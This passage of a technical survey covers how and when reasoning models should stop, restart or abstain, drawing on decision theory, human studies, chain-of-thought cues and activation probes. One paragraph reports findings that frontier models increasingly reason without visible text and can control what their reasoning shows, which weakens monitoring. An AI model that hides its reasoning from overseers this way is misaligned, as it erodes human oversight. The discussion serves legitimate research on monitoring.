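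More generally, if each block succeeds with probability *h* on a solvable problem and the fallback value is *r*, the next block is worth running while *p* is greater than *c* / (*h* × (1 − *r*)). Doubling the cost *c* to 0.04 raises this threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, and the model should stop after nine blocks. Raising the fallback value to 0.5 instead has the same effect, because a solution then adds only half as much to what the user would have had anyway. A model should therefore give up sooner when a person or a stronger model is ready to take over.

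As problems get harder, the model should at first work longer before giving up, then less, and eventually not try at all. If the chance of success per block falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it should stop after 18 blocks instead of 12, because each failure is weaker evidence that the problem is out of reach. At 0.04 it should stop after 10, and at 0.03 it should not start, so a small change in the estimated difficulty can move the right decision from a long attempt to none. *Make-or-Break* (Analytis, Wu and Gelastopoulos, 2019) traces a similar pattern to a 1972 model by the psychologist Kukla, in which people should put in more effort when success is barely within reach and none when a task is harder still.

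### Looking more than one step ahead

The one-step rule fails when a solution needs preparation. Suppose the model still has a 0.6 chance of being able to solve the problem and each block still costs 0.02, but no solution can appear in the first five blocks. After that, each block succeeds with probability 0.5 if the problem is solvable. A model that looks only one block ahead quits at once and earns nothing, because the first block cannot succeed. Yet working for up to seven blocks costs at most 0.14 and succeeds with probability 0.45.

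The best policy is to continue for up to 11 blocks, which earns 0.42 on average. After five blocks without a solution, the chance that the model can solve the problem is still 60 percent, because no solution would have appeared by then even if the problem were solvable. In the earlier example, five failed blocks lowered this chance from 60 to 33 percent. How much failed blocks lower the chance depends on when solutions to that kind of problem usually appear.

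Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each step of a game search as if it were the last, and showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. The shortcut can therefore work well when single steps often change which move looks best.

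The exact value of further thought is often impractical to calculate, but it can be bounded. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) starts from the observation that the true value lies between the one-step value and the value of perfect information, which is what the reasoner would gain if it had the results of all possible thinking immediately, without using any computation. In the delayed example, the one-step rule earns 0 and perfect information would be worth 0.6, because the model would solve every solvable problem without spending computation on it. The best real policy earns 0.42, which falls between these bounds.

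Analytis and colleagues studied the same difficulty with tasks that pay a large reward for success and nothing for failure, such as a grant application. A person can work on the risky task or switch to a safe one with steady pay. Progress on the risky task grows with time but varies randomly. With default settings, their formula puts the chance of having reached the goal at 1 percent after three units of time, 16 percent after four, 50 percent after five and 79 percent after six. The first three units look almost worthless by themselves, even though later success depends on the progress made in them.

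They compared the best policy with a shortsighted one that considers plans of every length but assumes the person will carry out whichever plan they choose. The shortsighted policy gives up too early because it ignores the chance to reconsider. For example, suppose a model scores 1 for completing a proof and loses 0.02 for each block of work. It has an idea that has a 0.1 probability of being promising, and two blocks of work will show whether it is. If it is, ten more blocks will complete the proof with probability 0.9. A model that had to commit to all 12 blocks would lose 0.24 for a 0.09 chance of success, so it shouldn't start. A model that can quit after two blocks loses only 0.04 by testing the idea. If the idea is promising, continuing loses another 0.20 for a 0.9 chance of success, an expected gain of 0.70. Since this happens one time in ten, the test is worth 0.07 on average, which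 is more than the 0.04 it loses, so the model should start. Being able to quit at the right time therefore makes harder problems worth attempting.

Analytis and colleagues also tested two simple strategies. In the first, a person decides only whether to start, then persists until they succeed or run out of time. In the second, they consider quitting at a few fixed points. Both strategies almost always outperformed the shortsighted policy and could come close to the best one. The people in their model can see exactly how well they are doing, but a reasoning model often can't measure how far it is from a solution, so persisting this way would be riskier for it.

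### Continuing, restarting or quitting

A model can also discard its text and start again. Whether it should depends on how the chance of success per block is changing, and why. If the chance is rising, as when a proof is nearly complete, the model should continue, because a restart would throw away its progress. If the chance is constant, a restart gains nothing. If the chance is falling, the attempt may have taken a wrong turn that a fresh one would avoid, or the problem may be beyond the model, in which case a fresh attempt would also fail and the model should quit.

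Suppose a model can solve a problem, but only half of its attempts start on the right track. The first block of every attempt is preparation and can't produce a solution. After that, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 per block if it is on the right track, and never succeeds otherwise. A model that never restarts will fail half the time, however many blocks it uses. If it restarts whenever three blocks have passed without a solution, it will eventually succeed, after 8.75 blocks on average. Restarting after two blocks raises the average to 10, because too much of the work is preparation. Restarting after four raises it to 8.9, because the model spends too long on attempts that are on the wrong track.

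Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published the general theory in 1993. They considered algorithms that make random choices and always reach a correct result, but take an unpredictable time. If the probabilities of the running times are known, the best strategy is to restart at the same fixed limit, as in the example. If they are unknown, the algorithm can use limits of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on, in some unit of time. This schedule tries many short runs and occasionally a longer one. Its expected time exceeds that of the best fixed limit by at most a logarithmic factor, and no other schedule can guarantee much better. Programs that solve logic puzzles and scheduling problems commonly use restarts of this kind, because a few unlucky runs can take far longer than the rest.

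The theory doesn't cover quitting, because it assumes that a solution will eventually come. To add quitting to the example, suppose again that the model has only a 0.6 chance of being able to solve the problem. With a limit of three blocks per attempt and a cost of 0.02 per block, it should quit after five failed attempts. By then, the chance that it can solve the problem has fallen to 0.18, and a sixth attempt would cost slightly more than it is worth.

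The theory also assumes that attempts are independent, which is only partly true of reasoning models. A restart removes the abandoned work that Feng and colleagues found harmful, but every attempt comes from the same model, so mistakes caused by something it learned wrongly will tend to recur. Five failed attempts with the same false starting assumption are little more informative than one, and a sixth is unlikely to help. Restarts are most useful when each attempt takes a different approach.

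### When people give up

People also respond to how likely they are to succeed and how much work a solution would take. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) gave participants unsolvable water-jar problems, in which the solver pours water between jars to measure out a required amount, after truthfully telling them how likely a problem was to be solvable. People worked longer when that probability was higher and when the problem allowed more distinct arrangements of water. Likewise, in the worked example, the model should stop after seven blocks if the starting probability that it can solve the problem is 0.3, and after 17 if it is 0.8. Working longer on larger problems also makes sense, because each failed move rules out a smaller share of the possibilities.

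A better fallback can also make people quit sooner. In *On the prospect of knowing*, Risko, Huh and colleagues (2017) gave university students anagrams with several solutions. Some knew that they would receive the answers after giving up. Over four experiments, they found that knowing this can reduce persistence.

Continuing also takes up time the solver could use for something else. Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, had people divide their time between two sets of letters and find as many words as possible in each. They switched often and spent more time on the set that yielded more words. Yet after finding their last word, they waited longer before leaving the less productive set. When words come slowly, a long gap is normal, so it is weaker evidence that none are left. A model with one budget for many problems faces a similar choice, since any block it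 uses on one problem is unavailable for the others.

In an older psychological account, people work on a problem until their confidence in an answer reaches a set target. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, points out that a person who followed only this rule would never stop working on a problem they couldn't solve. In the diminishing criterion model, which Ackerman proposed in 2014, people accept less confidence as time passes and also limit how long they will work. Lowering the standard can be reasonable, because an answer that wasn't good enough earlier may be the best available once a better one becomes unlikely. But a person who lowers it and never considers abstaining will spend longest on the hardest problems and then guess, much as reasoning models often do.

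Ackerman's new model adds a level of confidence below which people give up. In three experiments, 596 participants chose an answer, rated their confidence in it, and then either submitted it or opted out, for instance by clicking "I don't know". Some solved verbal analogies and others answered general knowledge questions. On the analogies, people were less confident in submitted answers that had taken them longer, as the 2014 model predicts. But the confidence at which they opted out stayed about the same however long they had spent on the question.

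This flat threshold reflects well on human judgment. If people hated to waste effort they had already spent, they would become less willing to quit as time went on, and Ackerman found no sign of that. The best rule in the worked example is also a flat threshold. The model stops when the probability that it can solve the problem drops below 0.1, however many tokens it has used, and its past effort matters only as evidence about that probability. The match is loose because Ackerman's participants rated their current answer, not their chance of finding a better one. They also had to choose an answer before they could opt out, though a pilot study found that this made no significant difference to how often they did so.

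People still opted out less often than they should have. In one condition, 63 participants began with a bonus of 60 pence and lost four pence for every wrong answer. Correct answers earned nothing, so the best strategy was to opt out of every question immediately, but only one person did. The group opted out of 23 percent of questions, compared with 12 percent in a group that gained two pence for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. Some participants may have wanted to solve the puzzles, or thought the researchers expected them to try.

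People were also often slow to opt out. In data from Ackerman's 2014 study, those who used both options took an average of 44 seconds to reply "I don't know" to a word puzzle, compared with 26 seconds to submit an answer. So although people respond sensibly to the odds, they share some of the reluctance to abstain that researchers have found in reasoning models.

### Wrong estimates, false successes and the cost of checking

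The worked example assumes that the model's probability estimates are correct. Moderate errors do little harm. If the true chance that the model can solve the problem is 0.6 but it estimates 0.9, it stops after 20 blocks instead of 12 and earns 0.37 instead of 0.41. If it estimates 0.3, it stops after 7 blocks and also earns about 0.37.

Large errors are more serious. If the true chance is only 0.1 and the model estimates it at 0.6, it will work for up to 12 blocks on problems that are barely worth starting, and lose 0.13 per problem on average. A developer could make this mistake by setting the rule on ordinary benchmark questions when users bring much harder ones. Hansen and Cohen (1992), in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines*, showed that a program could calculate the best rule for monitoring a task if it had an explicit model of running times, costs and payoffs, and could otherwise learn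 the same rule from experience. This is only a partial remedy, because learning also needs experience of similar tasks.

The example also assumes that the model recognises a correct solution. That is reasonable for a Sudoku or a program with thorough tests, but not for a proof, where reasoning models have often claimed success wrongly. Suppose that each block also has a 0.1 chance of producing a wrong answer that the model accepts, whether or not the problem is solvable, and that a wrong answer scores −0.5. The expected loss from wrong answers is then 0.05 per block, more than twice the cost of the tokens, and the model should stop after 5 blocks instead of 12. Continuing is therefore riskier for a model that checks its work badly, even if it finds correct solutions just as often.

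Research on anytime algorithms deals with a related problem. These algorithms always have some solution available and improve it as they run, like a route planner that starts with a rough route and keeps looking for shorter ones. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001) examines when to stop such an algorithm and act on its current solution. An earlier method by Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) adjusts how it monitors an algorithm according to how unpredictable the algorithm's progress is, how well the monitor can judge the current solution, and the overhead of monitoring. A route planner can measure the length of its current route, but a reasoning model may fail to detect that its solution to a contest problem is incomplete, and an incomplete solution may earn no credit.

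Finally, deciding whether to continue takes computation too. Analytis and colleagues estimate that finding the best policy for their task would take about a million calculations, even if they divided time and performance into only 100 steps each. Horvitz and colleagues suggested working out policies in advance when such calculations would be too slow in real time. In the worked example, once someone has calculated the limit of 12 blocks, the model only has to count them. Even if it considered quitting only once every ten blocks, it would stop after ten and earn 0.402 per problem, compared with 0.407 for the best rule.

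A count of failed blocks leaves out everything else about the attempt, such as whether the model is repeating itself. Better evidence would let the model quit hopeless problems sooner and persist with promising ones. Under the same theory, if a perfect test could show at the start whether the model would ever solve a problem, the model would abstain immediately on the hopeless ones and work on the others until it succeeded. It would earn 0.54 per problem instead of 0.41, so the test would be worth at most 0.13, the amount deducted for about 6,700 tokens of reasoning. An imperfect test would be worth less.

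## Signs of coming failure in the text and inside the model

Evidence that a model cannot solve a problem could come from the question alone, the model's stated confidence, the wording of its chain of thought, or its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers often rate such a sign by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect sign scores 1.

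### Asking the model

The test that takes the least compute is to ask the model for its chance of success before it starts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this with 1,140 Python tasks, without letting the models reason before they gave an estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

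A developer cannot correct a model's overconfidence by subtracting a fixed number of points from its estimates, because the size of the error varies. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chances of completing them. Qwen3.5-9B was 38 points too optimistic on one benchmark and 41 on a harder one, while GLM-5.2 was 13 and 15 points too optimistic. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted 77 percent success and achieved 22 percent. In the worked example, an error of about that size made the stopping rule lose more than it earned.

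Kaddour and colleagues found that models' estimates of their own success tended to separate successes from failures better when made before starting than in a standard review of the finished work, though the differences were not always significant. Estimates made after reasoning still carry some information. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.75 for the confidence that seven reasoning models stated alongside their answers to multiple-choice questions.

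### Counting expressions of confidence and doubt

A model may also show signs of doubt without being asked. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied four open reasoning models, mainly on competition mathematics. Each model always chose the most likely next token, so it made one fixed attempt at each question, and a question counted as solved if that attempt gave the right answer.

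In one study, chains of thought often ended with confident remarks such as "So, no mistake" or doubtful ones such as "I'm not 100% sure". When doubtful remarks outnumbered confident ones near the end, the answer was wrong every time. When confident remarks dominated, it was right 80 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model.

To find earlier signs, they listed the expressions each model used and kept the ones whose frequency best predicted whether its answers were correct. For GPT-oss-20B, "wait" was the most useful and "so" was useless. They sorted the expressions they kept into confident ones, such as "exactly", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm stuck". Then they cut each chain into equal stages, typically 50, and measured how densely each kind occurred in each stage.

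This gives two curves per chain. On solved questions, the confident curve lay above the uncertain one and rose faster and faster. On unsolved questions, the uncertain curve lay on top and levelled off. The researchers' better indicator, ConfDiff, is the share of stages so far in which uncertain expressions were denser than confident ones. It predicts failure when

share of stages up to *s* with *D*<sub>U</sub> > *D*<sub>C</sub> is greater than *α*<sub>s</sub>

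where *D*<sub>U</sub> and *D*<sub>C</sub> are the two densities and *α*<sub>s</sub> is a threshold chosen for that stage. A second indicator uses the curvature of the gap between the curves. Each classified about 86 percent of questions correctly, and about the same when the researchers used separate questions to choose the phrases, set the thresholds and test the result.

For GPT-oss-20B, the prediction was already accurate 2 percent of the way through the chain. But a live monitor can't locate that point until the chain ends, so it has to use a token count or a guess at the final length.

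The choice of phrases also matters. When Zhang and colleagues randomly dropped half of them, average accuracy fell from 85 to 67 percent. Word lists also don't account for context. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) gives the example "x is positive but less than 1", where "but" doesn't signal a revision. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared the text before and after a model had settled on its answer and found "wait" and "but" among the most common markers of deliberation in both.

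Pandey and colleagues tried to allow for this by dividing the number of hedges in a chain by one more than the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check", reasoning that doubt matters less if the model acts on it. This ratio also averaged an AUROC of 0.75. The quarter of chains with no hedges were right 96 percent of the time, so the absence of hedges was a much better sign of success than their presence was of failure.

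Some failures may also show little uncertainty for a monitor to detect. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured uncertainty from the probabilities a model assigned to possible next tokens. Sometimes uncertainty built up throughout the chain of reasoning, and measuring it over the whole chain predicted failure best. In other cases the model seemed to commit early to a wrong path, and the opening of the chain predicted failure better than the whole because later uncertainty was mostly noise. The pattern they predicted held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. After an early commitment, repeated attempts may all give the same wrong answer, so agreement between them is poor evidence that the answer is right.

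The final answer alone gives a reader even less evidence of failure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

### Predicting failure before reasoning starts

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of failure before the model had written anything. They recorded the activations, a list of thousands of numbers, at the last token of the question, by which point the model has processed all of it. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and predicts success or failure depending on whether the total is above a threshold. This is a simple kind of probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from a model's activations.

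The classifier was trained on 80 percent of the questions and tested on the rest, with equal numbers of solved and unsolved ones. It was right 97 to 99 percent of the time. Its score also reflected effort, as solved questions that scored near the threshold took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those that scored further from it.

A probe with near-perfect accuracy may be relying on a shortcut. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes one that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, entirely because the tasks came in different formats. Zhang and colleagues did check for simple shortcuts. A classifier given only the name of each question's benchmark scored 63 to 67 percent, and one given features such as length and notation scored 56 to 72 percent. The activations therefore carried more information than these features, although other shortcuts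 remain possible.

Accuracy fell when the researchers trained and tested within a single benchmark. It was 89 to 96 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions, and 70 to 89 percent on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. The researchers attribute the lower figures to GSM8K having few unsolved questions to learn from. On programming tasks, the probe was 77 to 94 percent accurate, while predictions from the wording of the first 2 percent of the chain were 97 to 100 percent accurate, perhaps because a programming task can look manageable until the model starts work on it.

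The evidence that the probe transfers to new benchmarks is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many solved questions it flagged. The probe, trained on Humanity's Last Exam, flagged 90 to 100 percent of the unsolved questions in GSM8K and in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but a classifier that flagged every question would flag 100 percent of them.

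### Two monitors

Zhang and colleagues used both signs to cut attempts short. Their text monitor stops the chain when uncertain expressions dominate, then repeats the question with a note that it is beyond the model's capability and a request for a short outline of an approach. Their activation monitor predicts success or failure before reasoning begins. If it predicts failure, it starts the response with a prewritten admission, and the model continues with an outline. The researchers wrote the admission in both cases, so it is accurate only if the monitor's prediction is correct.

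The table shows the results with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Monitor | Accuracy change (points) | Failures flagged | Solved questions given up | Tokens saved on failures | Tokens saved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | Text | 0 | 100% | 0% | 62.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | Activations | −0.9 | 98.9% | 1.2% | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | Text | −2.3 | 63.3% | 3.0% | 37.7% | 8.9% |
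| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | Activations | −3.1 | 97.9% | 4.0% | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Text | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80.4% | 39.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Activations | −0.9 | 97.0% | 1.6% | 86.2% | 42.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Text | 0 | 100% | 0% | 55.4% | 16.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Activations | 0 | 96.9% | 0% | 93.6% | 27.9% |

The saving of 62.7 to 93.6 percent counts only failed questions and uses the better monitor for each model. Over all questions, the better monitor saved 16 to 42 percent. The activation monitor saved little on GPT-oss-20B because the model sometimes rejected the ready-made admission and started reasoning again.

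The text monitor's perfect scores mean 100 percent accuracy, with every failure flagged and no successes. That is hard to reconcile with the 86 percent accuracy of the sign it relies on. The 86 percent figure is the safer guide to how the monitor would do on new questions.

Telling the models to abstain had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues adapted a prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues had used successfully on unanswerable questions. The prompt told the models to admit when a problem was beyond them and not to spend too long on it. No model abstained on any question it had failed, and token use on those questions fell by less than 5 percent. Asking GPT-oss-20B to judge its own finished answers worked no better, as it rejected 46 percent of the wrong ones and 57 percent of the right ones.

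The outlines may be of some use as a fallback. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated them less misleading than the original responses for all four models and more helpful for three.

### What "unsolved" means

Between 97 and 100 percent of the failed attempts overran the 4,096-token limit, so they might have succeeded with a higher limit. In that case, the monitors would be stopping attempts at solvable problems.

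The appendices largely answer this objection. R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B averaged 4,030 tokens over all questions, including the 77 percent it solved. Most of the solved attempts must therefore have hit the limit too, so the researchers seem to have judged correctness from longer runs. When they raised the limit to each model's maximum, between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, every attempt finished, accuracy was the same, and the failed attempts averaged 5,000 to 6,000 tokens. The failures were therefore mostly wrong answers rather than unfinished ones, and the better monitor still saved 56 to 95 percent of the tokens used on them.

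The labels still rest on one attempt per question with one set of limits, which can matter a lot. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) gave two small models problems of intermediate difficulty and had them start afresh with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Excluding problems the models solved almost instantly, Ministral-3's solve rate rose from zero to 79 percent, while Gemma-4's stayed at 10 to 12 percent. A probe trained on Ministral's failures at the smallest budget would lead the model to abandon problems it usually solves with eight times as many tokens. For Gemma, labels from the smallest budget would still be nearly right at the largest.

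Luck also affects the labels. Bulut took 148 cases in which a model had succeeded in one to three of four attempts and increased the number of attempts to eight. In 55 of them, the model succeeded in three to five of the eight attempts. A single attempt at such a problem is close to a coin toss, so labeling the problem solved or unsolved from one attempt gives a classifier little information. The success rate over many attempts, at the budget users will get, would be a better label.

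### Ability or difficulty

A probe could predict failure by recognising a hard question, without detecting anything about how the current attempt is going. Bulut separates the two by splitting the AUROC into comparisons between attempts at the same problem and comparisons between attempts at different problems:

AUROC overall = *λ* × AUROC within problems + (1 − *λ*) × AUROC between problems

Here *λ* is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. With one attempt per problem, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, *λ* is zero, and we can learn nothing about individual attempts even from a perfect score.

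Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of reasoning, using 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem. In a separate collection of 192,000 DeepSeek R1 attempts, he predicted each result from other attempts at the same problem, without using the attempt's own text. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of published probes.

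A follow-up test found some information about individual attempts, but it was weak on average and came mainly from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of them, the failed attempts were unusually short because the model had answered without reasoning. The experiments used small models and one family of mathematics problems, so they don't rule out stronger signs in larger models, on other kinds of problems, or later in a chain.

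A probe that measures problem difficulty is enough for a decision made before reasoning starts, because that decision depends only on how likely the model is to solve the problem. Its limitation matters once an attempt is under way and the model has to choose between restarting and quitting, because the probe can't detect that an attempt has gone badly by chance on a problem the model could probably solve.

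Probes can pick up what is hard for a model, which is not always what is hard for a student. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used contest problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Its probes, which read activations before the model wrote anything, predicted the model's failures better than those ratings did. The longer GPT-oss-20B reasoned, the further the probes' predictions drifted from the ratings.

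The signal inside a model that it will fail may not be private to that model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether another would answer correctly. Because models tend to fail on the same questions, the researchers looked closely at cases where one was right and the other wrong. In those cases, a model's own activations predicted its correctness slightly better than the other model's activations on factual questions, but no better in mathematics. The main tests used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters without long reasoning. If the result holds for reasoning models, a small model could screen mathematics problems for a larger one, and "knowing its own limits" would misdescribe what such probes detect.

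Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that predicting success from the question gets harder as models reason more. On mathematics benchmarks, their linear probe's AUROC for GPT-oss-20B fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, although a more complex probe reached 0.76. A method that used only the words of the question fell from 0.68 to 0.58. Zhang and colleagues reported 98 to 99 percent accuracy for the same model. The studies used different questions and definitions of success, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a developer shouldn't expect 98 percent on new problems.

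### Reasoning that nobody can read

Several companies show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so users can't check its full wording for signs of failure. On summaries, the hedging ratio of Pandey and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.77 on full chains. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, only seven of 775 summaries contained no hedges, too few for the rule about hedge-free chains to be useful.

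The full text may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) linked the first trend to better pretraining and some changes in model design, and found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. Both studies concern oversight of AI agents, but their findings also matter for deciding when a model should give up, because a phrase counter misses any approach the model tries and rejects without writing it down.

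A developer can still read the model's activations whatever the model writes, and the stopping method of Davidov and colleagues does so throughout the chain of thought. A customer who uses the model through a company's service usually can't read them.

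## Rules that stop a model while it is reasoning

The simplest way to stop a model is to limit the number of tokens it can generate. This requires only a counter, and it caps the cost of each attempt. But the limit is the same whether the model is about to solve the problem or never will. A low limit cuts off solutions that take a long time to find, while a high one lets every hopeless attempt run longer.

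The right limit also depends on the questions. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 reasoning models in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*. They set each model's limit from the length of its chains on sound grade-school problems, so that it would cut off only a small share of them. On new problems of the same kind, the limits cut off 4.5 percent of the sound ones. On two collections that needed longer chains, they cut off 13 and 21 percent. On a collection with shorter chains, they cut off less than 1 percent of the sound questions, but also only 9 percent of the flawed questions they were meant to stop.

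A fixed budget can still be hard to beat when the questions are predictable. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses calibration data to choose between a fixed budget and a classifier based on the model's provisional answers.

### Abstaining when success becomes unlikely

Davidov and colleagues let the model choose at every token whether to continue or to end the attempt by abstaining. A correct final answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Abstaining earns a fixed amount *r* between 0 and 1, which represents the fallback value.

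The value of a partial chain, *V*, is the reward the model can expect if it continues without abstaining. Since a final answer earns either 1 or 0, this is simply a probability:

*V* = probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the chain so far

The model abstains as soon as *V* falls below *r*. If handing the problem to an expert is worth 0.3, for example, the model abstains when its chance of success drops below 30 percent.

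Davidov and colleagues prove several results about this rule, assuming *V* is known exactly. On average, the rule earns at least as much as always answering, always abstaining, or using *V* to decide once, right after reading the question. It earns more than always answering whenever the value of some chains can fall below *r*, because it abstains on those chains, which is worth more than continuing them, and leaves the rest alone.

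A single check later in the chain can do better, because a chain may fall below *r* and then recover. Suppose *r* is 0.3 and a chain's value at token 50 is 0.2. By token 100, its value rises to 0.8 in a quarter of cases and falls to 0 in the rest. Abstaining at token 50 earns 0.3. Waiting until token 100 earns 0.8 a quarter of the time and 0.3 otherwise, or 0.425 on average. Davidov and colleagues call the average amount lost by abstaining too early the expected recovery surplus. Their rule is guaranteed to match the later check only if this surplus is zero, as it is when chains that fall below *r* never recover in time.

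This exception exposes a gap in the theory, which is that the reward does not penalize token use. Abstaining at token 50 earns as much as abstaining at token 5,000. If token use didn't matter and *V* were known exactly, the best policy would be to finish every chain and abstain only on the wrong answers. The case for stopping early therefore depends on the benefit of using fewer tokens, which the formula leaves out.

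Another of the proofs shows that when the model abstains partway through, the gain in reward cannot exceed the amount by which the latest token changed *V*. If the chance of success declines gradually, the model abstains when *V* is only just below *r*, so it earns barely more reward than it would by continuing, and most of the benefit is in saved tokens.

Davidov and colleagues also prove that no abstention rule can beat theirs if the underlying model already earns the highest possible reward. Such a model would write a correct answer whenever one existed, so this result has little bearing on real models.

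### Estimating the chance of success

In practice, a developer has to estimate *V*. Davidov and colleagues had each model write complete solutions to many problems. They labelled every position in a solution 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, then trained a two-layer probe to predict the label at each position from the model's activations. When similar activations lead to both correct and wrong answers, the best prediction is the share that are correct, which is the probability the rule needs.

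They compared this method with rules applied only once, either right after the question or at a fixed token. Some of these rules used the same kind of probe. Others relied on asking the model whether it could answer, or on fine-tuning it to produce an explicit abstention signal. The table gives each rule's selective accuracy on OlympiadBench when the model abstains on 90 percent of problems.

| Model | Answers everything | Best rule using only the question | Best rule checking at token 100 | Rule checking at every token |
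|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The large improvement over the question-only rules suggests that the probe detects more than the question's difficulty. However, token 100 is arbitrary, as Davidov and colleagues acknowledge, and may come early in a solution. Part of the improvement over the fixed check may therefore come from using more of the solution rather than from choosing the right moment to stop.

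Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 answers 10 and gets about 6 right, but it would get 16 right if it answered them all. Without counting the saved tokens, abstaining on the other 90 is worthwhile if each abstention is worth more than about 0.11 of a correct answer. The threshold is about 0.38 for Qwen, which gives up many more correct answers.

The rule saves fewer tokens than deciding from the question alone. When both methods abstained on 10 percent of problems, the rule saved 63 to 86 percent as many tokens, and when both abstained on 90 percent, it saved 92 to 95 percent as many. On average, it abstained in the first half of the solution. A probe trained on grade-school problems worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself, so it had apparently learned more than the features of one dataset.

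The main limitation is that both models are small and neither is trained to reason at length. Models that write long chains often revise their work, so they may recover more often, and abstaining at the first low estimate may lose more correct answers. The fallback value is also fixed, and Davidov and colleagues point out that a nearly solved question can be worth continuing even when the model is only moderately confident. A developer who sets *r* directly needs the probe's estimates to be accurate probabilities, and the researchers found that their accuracy could be improved. If the developer only wants the model to abstain on a certain share of problems, the probe just has to rank chains correctly.

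### Adding a cost for tokens

Other methods include a penalty for token use in the stopping rule. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how a model's chance of success will change as it reasons further. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to maximise accuracy minus a penalty for length. The table compares these with Davidov's and Xie's methods.

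| Method | What it reads | When it stops | What follows | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidov and colleagues | Activations at every token | The chance of a correct final answer is below the fallback value | Abstention | Never worse than always answering, if the estimates are exact |
| Zabounidis and colleagues | Activations at regular intervals | No further amount of reasoning is forecast to repay its cost | The best answer so far | None |
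| Ehab and colleagues | Activations after each paragraph | A trained policy favours stopping | A forced answer | None for the trained policy |
| Xie and colleagues | Wording, every 250 tokens | Phrases about missing information are unusually frequent | The developer's choice, such as abstention | A limit on how often one version stops sound questions |

Re-FORC adds a small forecasting module to a model without changing the model itself. The module estimates the chance of a correct answer after 512 more tokens, 1,024 more, and so on up to 8,192. Let *ψ*(*t*) be the forecast for *t* more tokens, *λ* the cost of a token and *R* the reward already available. The expected gain from continuing is

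*ψ*(*t*) × (1 − *R*) − *λt*

and the model continues if this is positive for any *t*. If *R* is the fallback value, this is the same comparison as in the earlier worked example.

Forecasting at several reasoning lengths avoids the one-step rule's mistake of quitting when a solution needs preparatory steps. Users can also change the penalty for each token without retraining anything.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on four mathematics benchmarks. With the 4-billion-parameter model, their rule used 26 percent less compute than fixed limits at the same accuracy. When they set a high penalty per token, the models used a smaller share of their tokens on the hardest problems. But the forecasts were sometimes too optimistic, which kept the model working when it should have stopped. The forecasts can also guide the choice between models. A system that could switch between the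 three sizes reached a peak accuracy 1.7 points higher than the largest model alone.

OS-Pruner is a policy that gives a probability of stopping after each paragraph of reasoning. To train it, Ehab and colleagues interrupted completed chains after every paragraph, made the model answer, and recorded whether the answer was correct. The reward for stopping was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for each token used so far.

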